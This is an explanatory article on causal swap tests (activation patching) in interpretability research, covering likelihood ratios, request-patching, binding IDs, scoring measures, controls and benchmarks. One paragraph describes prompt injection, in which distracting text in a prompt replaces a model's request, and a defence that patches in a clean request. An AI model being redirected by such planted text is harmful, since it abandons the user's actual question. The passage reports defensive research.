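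The whole-sum program, by contrast, was perfectly accurate at every layer, including early ones where the network had not yet added anything. It predicts that the network will copy the source's answer, which happens whenever the swap moves enough information. Pîslar and colleagues call this program trivial. They suggest that the network may process different inputs in different ways, and propose combining several programs so that each explains the inputs it fits.

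In an earlier case study from 2021, Geiger and colleagues also found a partial fit. They took two networks trained on a difficult test of logical relations between sentences and compared each with a program that builds up the relation phrase by phrase. A BERT-based network with 88 per cent accuracy partly matched the program, while an older type of network with 46 per cent accuracy did not match it at all. The second result shows that networks don't match such programs automatically, but it is a weak test of the method because a network that can't do the task was unlikely to contain the right algorithm.

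### How much a combined answer should count

The value of a result depends on how much more likely it is under the hypothesis than under its rivals. In terms of odds,

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | hypothesis) / P(result | rivals)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio of 30 multiplies the odds by 30.

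Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher gives a hypothesis a 20 per cent chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4), and that a correct hypothesis would pass a swap test 90 per cent of the time. If the hypothesis predicts only that the model will copy the source's answer, many rival hypotheses predict the same, and the result might have an average probability of 60 per cent under them. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, so a success raises the hypothesis's probability from 20 to 27 per cent.

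Now suppose it predicts a combined answer that only 2 per cent of the rivals predict. The other 98 per cent may still reach that answer by accident, for instance because the swap damages the model and it guesses. If such accidents happen 1 per cent of the time,

P(result | rivals) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

and the ratio is 0.90 / 0.03 = 30. The table shows how quickly it shrinks as accidents become more common.

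| Predicted result | Chance of an accident | P(result given rivals) | Ratio | Probability of the hypothesis after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source's answer | – | 0.60 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Combined answer | 1% | 0.03 | 30 | 88% |
| Combined answer | 10% | 0.118 | 7.6 | 66% |
| Combined answer | 50% | 0.51 | 1.8 | 31% |

The last row is typical of tasks with two possible answers. If a damaged model outputs one of the two at random, a single combined answer is hardly better evidence than a copied one.

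Repeating the swap on new prompts guards against random accidents. A model that guesses between two answers has only one chance in 1,024 of giving the predicted one ten times in a row. But repetition doesn't help against a rival hypothesis that predicts the same answer for a different reason, since it will pass every time. In this example, such a rival limits the ratio for a single success to 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, even if accidents never happen. A researcher needs a different test to help against such a rival, or against a hidden pathway that reliably produces the predicted answer.

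Causal scrubbing excludes these swaps because of the worry that they may disrupt a model so much that a correct hypothesis fails. The ratio also partly addresses this worry. Suppose a correct hypothesis passes only half the time because of disruption. A success still has a ratio of 0.50 / 0.03, or about 17. A failure has a ratio of 0.50 / 0.97, or about 0.5, so it only halves the odds, whereas without disruption it would have divided the odds by about ten. Disruption therefore weakens the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a success.

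### One prompt's question, another prompt's story

Variengien and Winsor (2025) ran the broadest test of this kind in *Look Before You Leap*. They studied retrieval, where a model must find information in its prompt. Each of their prompts contains a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as "What is the city of the story?" They built 15 datasets in six domains, including translation, factual recall and type hints in Python code, and designed each dataset so that every request makes sense for every context. They tested 18 open models from four families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

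In a post, Alexandre Variengien illustrates a test of the hypothesis that a model first identifies what is being requested and then finds it in the context. The source prompt contains a story about Alice in London and a question about the city. The base prompt contains a story about Bob in Paris and a question about the character's name. The unaltered model answers "London" to the first and "Bob" to the second. The experimenters copy the residual stream at one layer from the last token of the source prompt to the same place in the base run. If that layer holds the request but not yet the answer, the model should find the city in Bob's story and answer "Paris".

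In Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result depended on the layer:

- Before layer 13, the swap made no difference, and the model gave the base answer ("Bob" in the example).
- At layers 15 and 16, it gave the combined answer ("Paris") as accurately as it normally answers questions.
- After layer 27, it gave the source answer ("London"), with more than 80 per cent of its usual confidence.

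The paper's definitions of the boundary layers appear to reverse the labels for the base and source answers, but its results follow the order given here. Accuracy on the combined answer jumped from zero to its maximum between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor think the model probably works out the request at the question's tokens over several layers, rather than in that one step, and that attention then copies the result to the last position.

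They call the effect request-patching and found it in other models too. They looked only at pairs of model and task where the unaltered model was right more than 70 per cent of the time. In 98 of these 106 pairs, a swap at the best layer gave the combined answer at least 70 per cent of the probability that the model normally gives to a correct answer. In 56 pairs the figure was above 90 per cent. The effect is also large when measured by counting correct answers.

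A swap can produce the predicted answer by chance more often than the size of the model's vocabulary suggests. A model disrupted by the swap might answer a random question about Bob's story, and if there are three possible questions, it will output "Paris" a third of the time. Variengien and Winsor accounted for this by setting zero on their accuracy scale at the score for answering a random request. The swaps in Pythia-2.8b, averaged over 100 random pairs of prompts at each layer, reached the top of that scale, so chance can't explain the result.

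The effect survived when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, which suggests that the swapped activation carries the meaning of the question and not only where in the prompt to look. Variengien gives another example. The source prompt is "A: Z, B: K, A: Z, B:", which the model should complete with K, and the base prompt is "B: 3, C: E, B: 3, C:", which it should complete with E. After the swap, the model answered 3, as expected if the swap carries the specific request to find what follows B. A general instruction to repeat what came before would have left the answer as E.

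The effect seemed to be absent in large models on the abstract induction task, in which the model continues a repeated pattern. Variengien and Winsor guess that the task is too simple, and large models too wide, for the two steps to occur in separate layers. This failure limits the claim that all these models process requests and contexts separately.

The hypothesis also led to a way to counter prompt injection, in which text in the prompt distracts a model into giving an answer unrelated to the question. If the distraction works by replacing the request, inserting the request from a clean prompt should undo it. On prompts with distracting text designed for each model, this raised accuracy from 0 to 70.5 per cent for Pythia-410m and from 15.5 to 97.5 per cent for Pythia-12b. The experimenters had to check only one clean prompt by hand.

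All of this evidence is about layers. It can't show which components process the request and retrieve the answer, because the swap replaces everything in the residual stream at the last position. Variengien and Winsor studied the components separately in Pythia-2.8b and found that the ones involved changed with superficial details of the prompt. On average, only 18 per cent of the components that contributed most to the answer on one prompt did so on another, compared with 83 per cent when they repeated the measurement on the same prompt. Some heads copied the city's name only when it was a particular city, such as Cusco or Valencia.

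The control was a normal run on a combined prompt, with the source's question written after the base's story. The attention heads and MLPs behaved similarly in this run and after the swap, with average differences below 12 per cent. The model therefore seems to find the answer in much the same way whether the request is swapped in or written in the prompt. The two-step program passes in 98 of 106 cases, but a hypothesis that assigned retrieval to a fixed set of heads would still be false.

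### Telling a new answer from damage

A program that predicts the results of several different swaps is harder for a model to match by accident. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts that name people's homes indirectly, such as one stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To output Bob's city correctly, a model has to link each person to the right country.

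They proposed that the model marks matching items with a shared label, which they call a binding ID. It adds one label to its activations for "Alice" and "France" and another to those for "Bob" and "Thailand":

activation for a name = vector for the name + name label k

activation for a country = vector for the country + country label k

Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose label matches his.

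If a prompt pairs Alice with France, replacing the activations for "France" with those for "Bolivia" from another prompt should make the model answer that Alice lives in La Paz. The pairing comes from the first prompt and the country from the second. LLaMA-30b did behave this way. Changing the position that the model registers for each name or country also made little difference, as expected if the model matches names to countries by label rather than by position.

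They then swapped the labels alone. They estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over 500 samples, so the inserted value comes from many source prompts. Swapping the labels on the two countries should make the model assign Bob's city to Alice, and swapping the labels on the two names instead should do the same. Swapping both pairs makes the labels match again, so the original answers should return.

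| Labels exchanged | Original answer, first person | Original answer, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

A damaged model that guessed between the two countries would be right about half the time, but accuracy falls almost to zero, so the model is systematically choosing the other country. The last row is even harder to explain as damage, because making both changes should then do more harm than making one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so a disturbance of that size is not enough by itself to produce these results.

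Label differences estimated from one task also work on another. On a version with three people and three countries, where guessing would give about 33 per cent accuracy, the model reached 88 per cent with label differences estimated from that task and 71 per cent with ones from a task about coloured shapes. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model uses another method, so labels aren't its only way of pairing items. Their experiments examine what the activations store but don't identify the heads that create or compare the labels, which a complete circuit hypothesis would have to do.

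To count as evidence, a swap should also fail when a model solves the task in another way. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers to continue patterns. After "cup pen cup, hat key", for example, the answer is "hat", because the first group follows the pattern ABA. After "cup pen pen, hat key", the answer is "key", because the pattern is ABB. If a model has learned the general rule, replacing the average activation for ABA with the average for ABB should switch its answer from "hat" to "key", even though the prompt stays the same.

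In some training sets every word could play either role, while in others each word was always an A or always a B, so a model could succeed by memorising each word's role. Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training, but the swap produced the predicted answer 98 per cent of the time in the first kind and almost never in the second. This shows that disturbing an accurate model does not automatically produce the predicted answer. It does not prove that the second kind had only memorised words, since a rule stored elsewhere or in another form would also be unaffected by this swap.

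### What the swap carries over

Some rival hypotheses predict the same combined answer but differ on what the model has computed before the swap. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, faced this problem with models that learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. In one of their tasks, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The examples can label the two answers "true" and "false", or use unrelated words such as "cat" and "dog". Models often perform surprisingly well with the unrelated labels.

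Tao and colleagues proposed that a model first works out the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the labels, then expresses it using the labels in the examples. In their test, the source prompt uses the labels "true" and "false", and the model answers "true". The base prompt uses "cat" for true and "dog" for false, contains a different pair of sentences, and the model answers "dog". They copy the residual stream at the last token from the source run into the base run. If the swap falls between the two steps, the model should take its judgement from the source and its wording from the base, and answer "cat".

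In Google's Gemma-7B, the model mostly still answered "dog" after swaps in the first 17 layers. After swaps at layers 18 to 20, it gave the predicted answer at least 70 per cent of the time for nearly all the sets of labels, and in later layers it increasingly gave the source's answer, "true". The team had set 70 per cent as adequate evidence and 90 per cent as very strong. A model guessing between two labels would score about 50 per cent, so 70 per cent is clearly better than chance but leaves many failures to explain. The team found similar patterns in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and in tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews.

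Another explanation predicts "cat" just as strongly. Perhaps the inserted activation contains only the source's sentences, and the model judges them in the remaining layers. Swaps of this kind can't rule that out, however many succeed. Tao and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which both prompts used "true" and "false" but posed different tasks. The base prompt still asked whether one sentence followed from the other, while the source prompt posed a task such as telling government documents from fiction. If the model had to judge the sentences after the swap, it would use the base prompt's task, which is the wrong one for them. It could give the source's answer reliably only if the inserted activation already contained that answer.

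In all but one setting, the source's answer became clearly more common than chance before the layers where the first experiment stopped working. This favours the two-step account. But the results varied more from task to task, and the predicted answer was only the source's own, in a test with two possible answers. Tao and colleagues also consider this the weaker of the two experiments, but it separates two accounts that the first could not.

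The same question arises when researchers swap single concepts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduced a study of the strategies its Claude models learn in training. The researchers worked with features, which are patterns of activity that each represent a concept and may span many neurons. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes two of the swaps, both in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

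In one experiment, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The hypothesis was that the model first identifies the state as Texas and then names its capital, Austin. If so, replacing the features for Texas with those for California should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. If the model had gone directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", the swap would not have changed the answer.

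However, a prompt about a Californian city would have produced "Sacramento" anyway, so that answer is evidence for two steps only if the inserted features represent the state and don't already contain the name of its capital. Making the same replacement in a prompt that asks something else about Texas would test this. The study also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas. The swap shows that the state can determine the answer, but it doesn't rule out that the direct route normally contributes too.

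The second swap used the prompt "the opposite of small is", which the model normally completes with "large". When the researchers replaced the features for "antonym" with those for "synonym", the model answered "little". This answer combines the word "small" from the prompt with the operation from the inserted features. The model would not have answered "little" if it had ignored the swap or copied an answer about some other word.

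## How the predicted answer is compared with the observed one

A swap that turns "large" into "little" is a striking result, but a hypothesis about a circuit should hold for many prompts. Researchers therefore run hundreds or thousands of swaps and report a score. In outline:

1. Choose pairs of base and source prompts, and write down the answer the hypothesis predicts for each pair.
2. Choose the site of the swap: the component, the layer and the token position.
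3. Run both prompts unaltered, and drop the pairs that the model already gets wrong.
4. Run the swaps and record the model's probabilities for the possible answers.
5. Calculate the score.
6. Repeat the experiment with control swaps, for which the hypothesis predicts a different result.

The order matters because a researcher who has seen the results can adjust the earlier steps to suit them. In an experiment in *ObserverBench* (2026), the plan required a Qwen model to choose correctly among three candidates on 95 per cent of prompts. It scored 93 per cent, so the researchers stopped before looking at any intervention. Their new plan kept that threshold but admitted only prompts where the model already preferred the right candidate by a set margin. Of 3,072 new prompts, 2,612 qualified. Such filtering narrows the claim. On the unfiltered prompts, the model's actual next token was the desired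 one only 24 per cent of the time.

### Four measures on one invented table

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model's top answer is the predicted one. The other common measures use the probabilities:

- **Logit difference:** the logit of the predicted answer minus the logit of the base run's answer. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.
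- **Normalised token probability:** the probability of the predicted answer after the swap, divided by its probability on an ordinary prompt where it is the right answer.
- **KL divergence:** the sum over all tokens of P × ln(P / Q), where P is a token's probability on that ordinary prompt and Q its probability after the swap. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

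In the earlier example, the swap moves a question about a city into a run on a story about Bob in Paris. The base answer is "Bob", the source answer is "London", and the predicted answer is "Paris". The ordinary prompt for comparison is Bob's story followed by the question about the city. The numbers below are invented and cover four such pairs, with a model that can output only four tokens.

| Run | Predicted | Base | Source | Unrelated | Match? | Logit difference | Normalised probability | KL |
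|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | – | 3.11 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Base run, no swap | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.05 | – | −3.11 | 0.04 | 2.68 |
| Swap 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Swap 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | yes | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Swap 3 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no | −0.41 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Swap 4 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.90 | no | 0 | 0.05 | 2.55 |

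For swap 1, the logit difference is ln(0.81 / 0.09) = 2.20 and the normalised probability is 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90. The KL divergence is

0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.81) + 0.04 × ln(0.04 / 0.09) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.05) ≈ 0.05

Over the four swaps, interchange intervention accuracy is 50 per cent, the mean logit difference is 0.55, the mean normalised probability is 0.46 and the mean KL divergence is 0.94.

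The measures disagree about swaps 3 and 4. Swap 4 scores better on logit difference, covering half the distance from the base run (−3.11) to the ordinary prompt (3.11). But it has only suppressed the base answer. The model now outputs an unrelated word 90 per cent of the time, and the other two measures show almost no progress towards the predicted answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this case in particular, because the base answer starts with a high probability and almost any damage will lower it. They still trust logit difference the most, but advise checking the base and predicted answers separately.

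Accuracy has a different fault, which is that it counts swap 2 as a success and swap 3 as a failure although the probability of the predicted answer differs by only nine points. When several components each contribute a little, accuracy may attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to change the model's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for finding a circuit. Accuracy can be a good fit for confirming one, since the question is then whether the model gives the predicted answer.

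### What the controls rule out

A high score shows that the swaps often produced the predicted answers. Four controls help to show why.

- **A source prompt with the same value.** If the source also asks for a character's name, but about another story, the model should still answer "Bob". If it often doesn't, the swap itself is disruptive, or the site carries something the hypothesis leaves out.
- **An unrelated component.** Swapping a component of similar size that the hypothesis leaves out should not produce "Paris". If it does, the information is spread widely or the test is too easy.
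- **A random direction of equal size.** Moving the activation just as far in a random direction should not produce "Paris" either. This rules out the explanation that any sufficiently large change would do.
- **New prompts.** The score should hold on prompts that played no part in choosing the site. This rules out a site that only suited the first set.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) combines two of these controls. It selects heads on one batch of prompts, evaluates them on another, and compares them with 120 random sets of heads from the same layers. It repeats the experiments five times with different random seeds, but in some conditions the prompts are the same each time, so agreement between those runs isn't evidence that the result holds for new prompts.

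Comparison with random directions can overturn a result. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested a direction that was supposed to carry a cue in the prompt. On two separate sets of prompts, removing that direction had no clear effect, while removing a control direction had an effect that was at least as large and statistically distinguishable from zero. The matching swap test was largely inconclusive because the edits along the control directions were less than half as large as those along the proposed one.

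Even a random change of the same length as the tested one may be too weak a comparison. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most random directions are nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses, so a random change does less damage than a meaningful one of the same length. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) therefore adjusts each random change until it affects later computation as much as the tested one does. The binding ID experiments matched random vectors to the tested change only in length, so scaling them up to do equal damage would have made the test harder.

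### Choosing the best site, and tasks with two answers

Researchers often test every layer or every head and report the best result. Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small carries the variable, and after each swap the model is equally likely to give either of two answers. With 50 swaps per head, each head should score about 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about seven points. But the best of the 144 will score about 68 per cent on average, if their results are independent. On 50 new prompts, that same head should score only about 50 per cent.

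*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience demonstration of this error. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, because they had not corrected for testing many regions, found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The paper finds similar false positives in a language model with random weights, where many internal quantities correlate with the sentiment of film reviews. It recommends also running the whole analysis on a randomised network, because a method that finds a convincing variable there would probably find one in any network.

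Choosing the site on some prompts and testing it on others removes this inflation. Another option is to give the controls the same advantage. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) takes the best of several attempts for its proposed interventions, so it does the same for its random ones. The proposed interventions still did better than the random ones in all four subject areas, though only barely in paintings.

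Two-answer tasks also make agreement cheap. A common correction, which *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) applies to a different kind of agreement, puts chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for random guessing turns 70 per cent agreement into a score of 0.40 when there are two possible answers and 0.63 when there are five. The 70 per cent that Tao and colleagues set as adequate evidence in their two-label tests therefore corresponds to a score of 0.40.

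The correction assumes that a model without the variable guesses, which may not be true. If a researcher draws pairs of Python prompts at random, and sets and strings are equally common, half the pairs will have the same type. A swap that has no effect will then agree with the hypothesis on all of those pairs and none of the others, which gives 50 per cent agreement overall. Combining the two groups hides the difference between a useless site and a noisy one, so it is better to report the groups separately.

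Some uncertainty comes simply from having too few swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a formula for the number n that guarantees a score within ε of its true value, with probability 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of five percentage points at 95 per cent confidence requires 738 swaps. With 50 swaps, the guaranteed margin at the same confidence level is 19 points. The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the number of swaps beforehand. Someone who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good needs wider intervals. Asiaee also gives methods that allow for repeated checking and adapt to how much the results vary.

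A hypothesis can do well on a test that swaps each variable with probability 0.1 and badly on one that swaps half of the variables at once, because the two tests measure different things. Running more swaps therefore doesn't help if they are the wrong kind.

### What Zhang and Nanda found in 2023

Before 2023, most studies chose their own measure and their own way of producing the altered prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed how much these choices could change the results. They copied activations from a normal run into a run on an altered prompt, which they made either by replacing a key word with a similar one ("The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum") or by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens.

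An influential earlier study used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same peak with noise, around layer 16, but hardly any peak when they replaced words instead. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words, depending on how many layers they restored at once.

The researchers looked for the reason in the indirect object circuit. On normal prompts, the Name Mover heads put 58 per cent of their attention on the right name. When the researchers exchanged the names, the heads behaved the same way with the roles reversed. With noise, the heads put 26 per cent of their attention on one name and 21 per cent on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct the Name Movers then recovered only about half of the logit difference, whereas restoring them after the names were exchanged recovered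 all of it. So the noise seems to have broken the mechanism as well as removed the information it works on.

The choice of measure also affected the results. In the factual recall experiments with replaced words, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times as much effect as the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. Measuring by probability also failed to reveal a head that makes the right name less likely. That name had a probability of only 0.03 on the altered prompts, so the head could lower it by at most 0.03.

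What a swap can find depends on which word the researcher replaces. Altering the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the three Name Movers, while altering the first mention and the other name found all three with nearly every method. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words, using logit difference, and trying several replacements. They tested only swaps that restore a behaviour, in models of up to six billion parameters. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) still lists the choice of measure and the choice of altered prompt among the pitfalls of patching.

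### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with shared tasks and scores, so researchers can compare methods without choosing their own. It has one track for circuits and one for causal variables. In the circuit track, a low score means that circuits of many sizes behave much like the full model. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods 0.02, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark.

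In the variable track, an entrant proposes where a model stores a certain variable, and the benchmark measures interchange intervention accuracy. One such variable is the carry in two-digit addition, which is 0 in 52 + 21 = 73 and 1 in 18 + 15 = 33. If a swap moves only the carry from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 83. The benchmark fixes the source prompts, includes only models that get at least 75 per cent of a task right, and keeps some test prompts private. The private prompts for the indirect object task use names that don't occur in the training prompts.

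The table gives some of the results that Arad and colleagues list. The first number is the average over layers and test sets, and the number in parentheses is for the best layer. Sparse autoencoders are networks that split an activation into many features, which researchers hope are easier to interpret than neurons.

| Variable and model | Whole vector | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | DAS |
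|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the right answer, Gemma-2 | 61 (100) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 95 (97) |
| Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 | 44 (77) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 77 (93) |
| Carried 1, Gemma-2 | 29 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 31 (35) |
| Carried 1, Llama-3.1 | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

DAS did best overall, and autoencoder features did no better than neurons. No method found a clean carry variable in Gemma-2. The model may add numbers some other way, or it may store the carry in a form that these methods can't isolate.

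The best layer's score can be misleading, as the first row shows. Swapping the whole vector scored 100 per cent at its best layer, slightly more than DAS, but probably only because it copied a finished answer from a late layer. The average gives less weight to a single lucky or trivial layer, but it also includes layers where the variable may not exist yet. Neither score measures how well a hypothesis predicts the results at a layer specified in advance.

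In the competition, new variants of DAS that use non-linear functions raised the average score for locating the variable "country of a city" in Llama-3.1 from 58 to 70 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and call for more controls.

### Language models as experimenters

Writing predictions and running swaps is slow, and researchers have begun to hand this work to language models. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built 84 test cases from small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the role of each of their 163 components is known. A language model agent receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It observes each component, proposes what it does, writes code to test the proposal,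 and revises the proposal up to three times if the test fails.

| Model | Right type of role | Right description of the task | Code ran without error | Soundness of test plans (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

One of the five role types covers 72 of the 163 components, so always naming that type would score 44 per cent. The agents clearly did better than this, but their detailed descriptions of components were weaker, scoring between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1.

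On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models almost always proposed a hypothesis that fitted their observations, but their tests were less reliable. In one good plan, the agent proposed that a component detects the letter "x". It planned to swap activations in both directions between positions with and without an "x", and predicted that the output would change as if the letter itself had changed. In a poor plan, the agent proposed that a component combines information from earlier tokens to detect spam, but none of its planned interventions tested whether the component combined information.

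Removing the testing stage lowered the share of tasks described correctly by 1 to 14 percentage points, so most of the correct descriptions didn't depend on it. An agent can evidently guess well from examples, which means a correct answer doesn't show that it ran a good experiment. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It described as many of them correctly but intervened on the model in only 15.

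Another test used an arithmetic circuit with ten components in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. These were the leading models of early 2026. Newer ones may well do better, but the same checks would apply to their experiments.

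### When a swap works only some of the time

How high a score should be depends on the test. A natural upper limit is how often the model answers correctly without a swap, since *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) found that interchange intervention accuracy drops on inputs the model gets wrong. A better limit is how often the answer stays the same when the source prompt has the same value. If those swaps preserve the answer 99 per cent of the time, a 70 per cent success rate leaves a real shortfall to explain, but if they preserve it only 72 per cent of the time, disruption from swapping could account for nearly all of the shortfall.

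Damage also tends to show in the wrong answers, because a damaged model often produces unrelated words, as in swap 4 of the invented table. A random change with an equal effect on later layers should cause similar failures.

If the hypothesis is partly right, the harmless swaps should work and the failures should follow a pattern. For example, the swap might succeed on all questions about cities but fail on all questions about names, or succeed on short stories but not long ones. The researcher can then restrict the hypothesis to the cases it fits and test the restricted version on new prompts, since the restriction was chosen to fit the results on the original ones.

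If there is a backup mechanism, the harmless swaps work, but in the failed ones the model keeps giving the base answer because a second component still carries the base value. Swapping both components together should then raise the success rate. Heimersheim and Nanda add that backups are usually incomplete. In one study, backups replaced about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so ablating a component that normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.3. Holding the backup at its normal value during the ablation should reveal the full 1.0.

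The same problem arises whenever the effect of one component depends on another. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect researchers measure by patching a component always includes such interactions, and argue that they should report them instead of trying to remove them. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measure the interaction between two components A and B with four runs:

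interaction = Y(both changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed)

Y is the logit difference. When only A is changed, B is held at its original value instead of responding to A. Suppose Y is 3.0 with neither component changed, 2.5 with either one changed alone, and 1.0 with both changed. Each change alone lowers Y by 0.5, but both together lower it by 2.0, so the interaction is −1.0. Patching one component at a time would have badly underestimated their joint effect.

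In the indirect object circuit, Kadu and colleagues changed a head that directs the Name Movers and checked whether a Name Mover's output still had the same effect. The interaction, meaning the change in that effect, was 2.6 per cent of the effect in a typical run, although the largest value in a run was typically 17 per cent. The interaction was also small on 24 new prompts, by limits they had set beforehand. Their comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those interactions were too close to the computation's numerical error to measure reliably.

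## Worked example: swapping a variable's type in Python code

Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that tracks a variable's type in two steps, using two attention heads. It is simple enough that we can predict by hand what each swap should do. Some swaps would support the two-step account, while others would succeed even if the model worked differently.

### The circuit

Gao and colleagues found the circuit on a task called `set_or_string_fixedvarname`, in which the variable is always named `current`. The model has 475 million weights, including those forced to zero, according to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the code released with the paper.

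In the two-step algorithm described earlier, head 73 in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the `set()` or `""` token. Head 26 in layer 6 then uses the name as its query and key to find that token, and copies the type from there to the end of the prompt.

A channel is one number in a head's query, key or value vector. In most of these models each head has 16 channels of each kind, but the circuit needs only a few:

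| Head | Query/key channels | Value channels |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 73 | 3 | 8 |
| Layer 6, head 26 | 2, 5, 14 | 1, 11 |

These four query/key channels and three value channels have 100 edges (individual nonzero weights) connecting them to the rest of the network. The equivalent parts of the team's simplest circuit, which closes a string with the right quotation mark, have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues think the type circuit may be hard to understand without examples from the task.

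The name passes through a single value channel in layer 4. One number can mark a position as belonging to `current`, but it can hardly distinguish hundreds of names. Pruning kept only the parts required for the task, which has only one name. The head may well use other channels for other names, so a researcher who wants to swap names should move the head's whole output at that token, not just channel 8.

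The team chose three circuits to interpret because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They say they are "confident" about the circuit for quotation marks and "reasonably confident" about one that counts brackets. For the type circuit, they write only that they "believe" the model works this way, based on inspecting the circuit. They also say they checked their descriptions of individual nodes with manual activation patching, but don't list those experiments or their results.

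### Two other ways to get the right answer

The predictions below are derived from the two-step account and from two rivals, and are not results that Gao and colleagues report.

One rival hypothesis is that the layer-6 head ignores names and copies the most recent type. This rule always gives the right answer when the prompt contains only one variable. It is also natural for these models to learn. Gao and colleagues noticed that the values of some key channels grow steadily through the prompt, which makes a head attend more to recent tokens.

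The other rival hypothesis is that the model stores the type at the name, instead of the name at the type. The `current` in the first line can't hold the type, because `set()` comes after it and attention only carries information forward. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) makes the same point about the sentence "Tim loves tea", where nothing about tea can reach the token "Tim". But a later mention of `current` could hold the type, if heads in the first few layers copied it there for the layer-6 head to read. The published example has no later mention, so this hypothesis applies only to longer programs. Each prompt below includes the extra line `print(current)` so that the hypothesis can be tested.

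The prompt with one variable is:

```
current = set()
print(current)
...
current
```

A researcher can make two swaps. The **value swap** replaces the value that the layer-6 head reads at `set()` with the value it reads at `""` in a prompt that begins `current = ""`. The **name swap** replaces the layer-4 head's output at `set()` with its output in a prompt that begins `total = set()`. This labels the set `total`.

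The **name exchange** needs two variables of different types. The base prompt is:

```
total = ""
current = set()
print(current)
...
current
```

The source prompt has the same lines, but defines `current` first:

```
current = set()
total = ""
print(current)
...
current
```

The correct completion in both runs is `.add`. The researcher takes the layer-4 head's output at the two type tokens in the source run and inserts it at the type tokens on the same lines of the base run. This labels the string on the first line `current` and the set on the second line `total`. The layer-6 head should then match `current` to the string, and the model should write `+=`. The swap doesn't change either type, and neither run produces `+=` without it.

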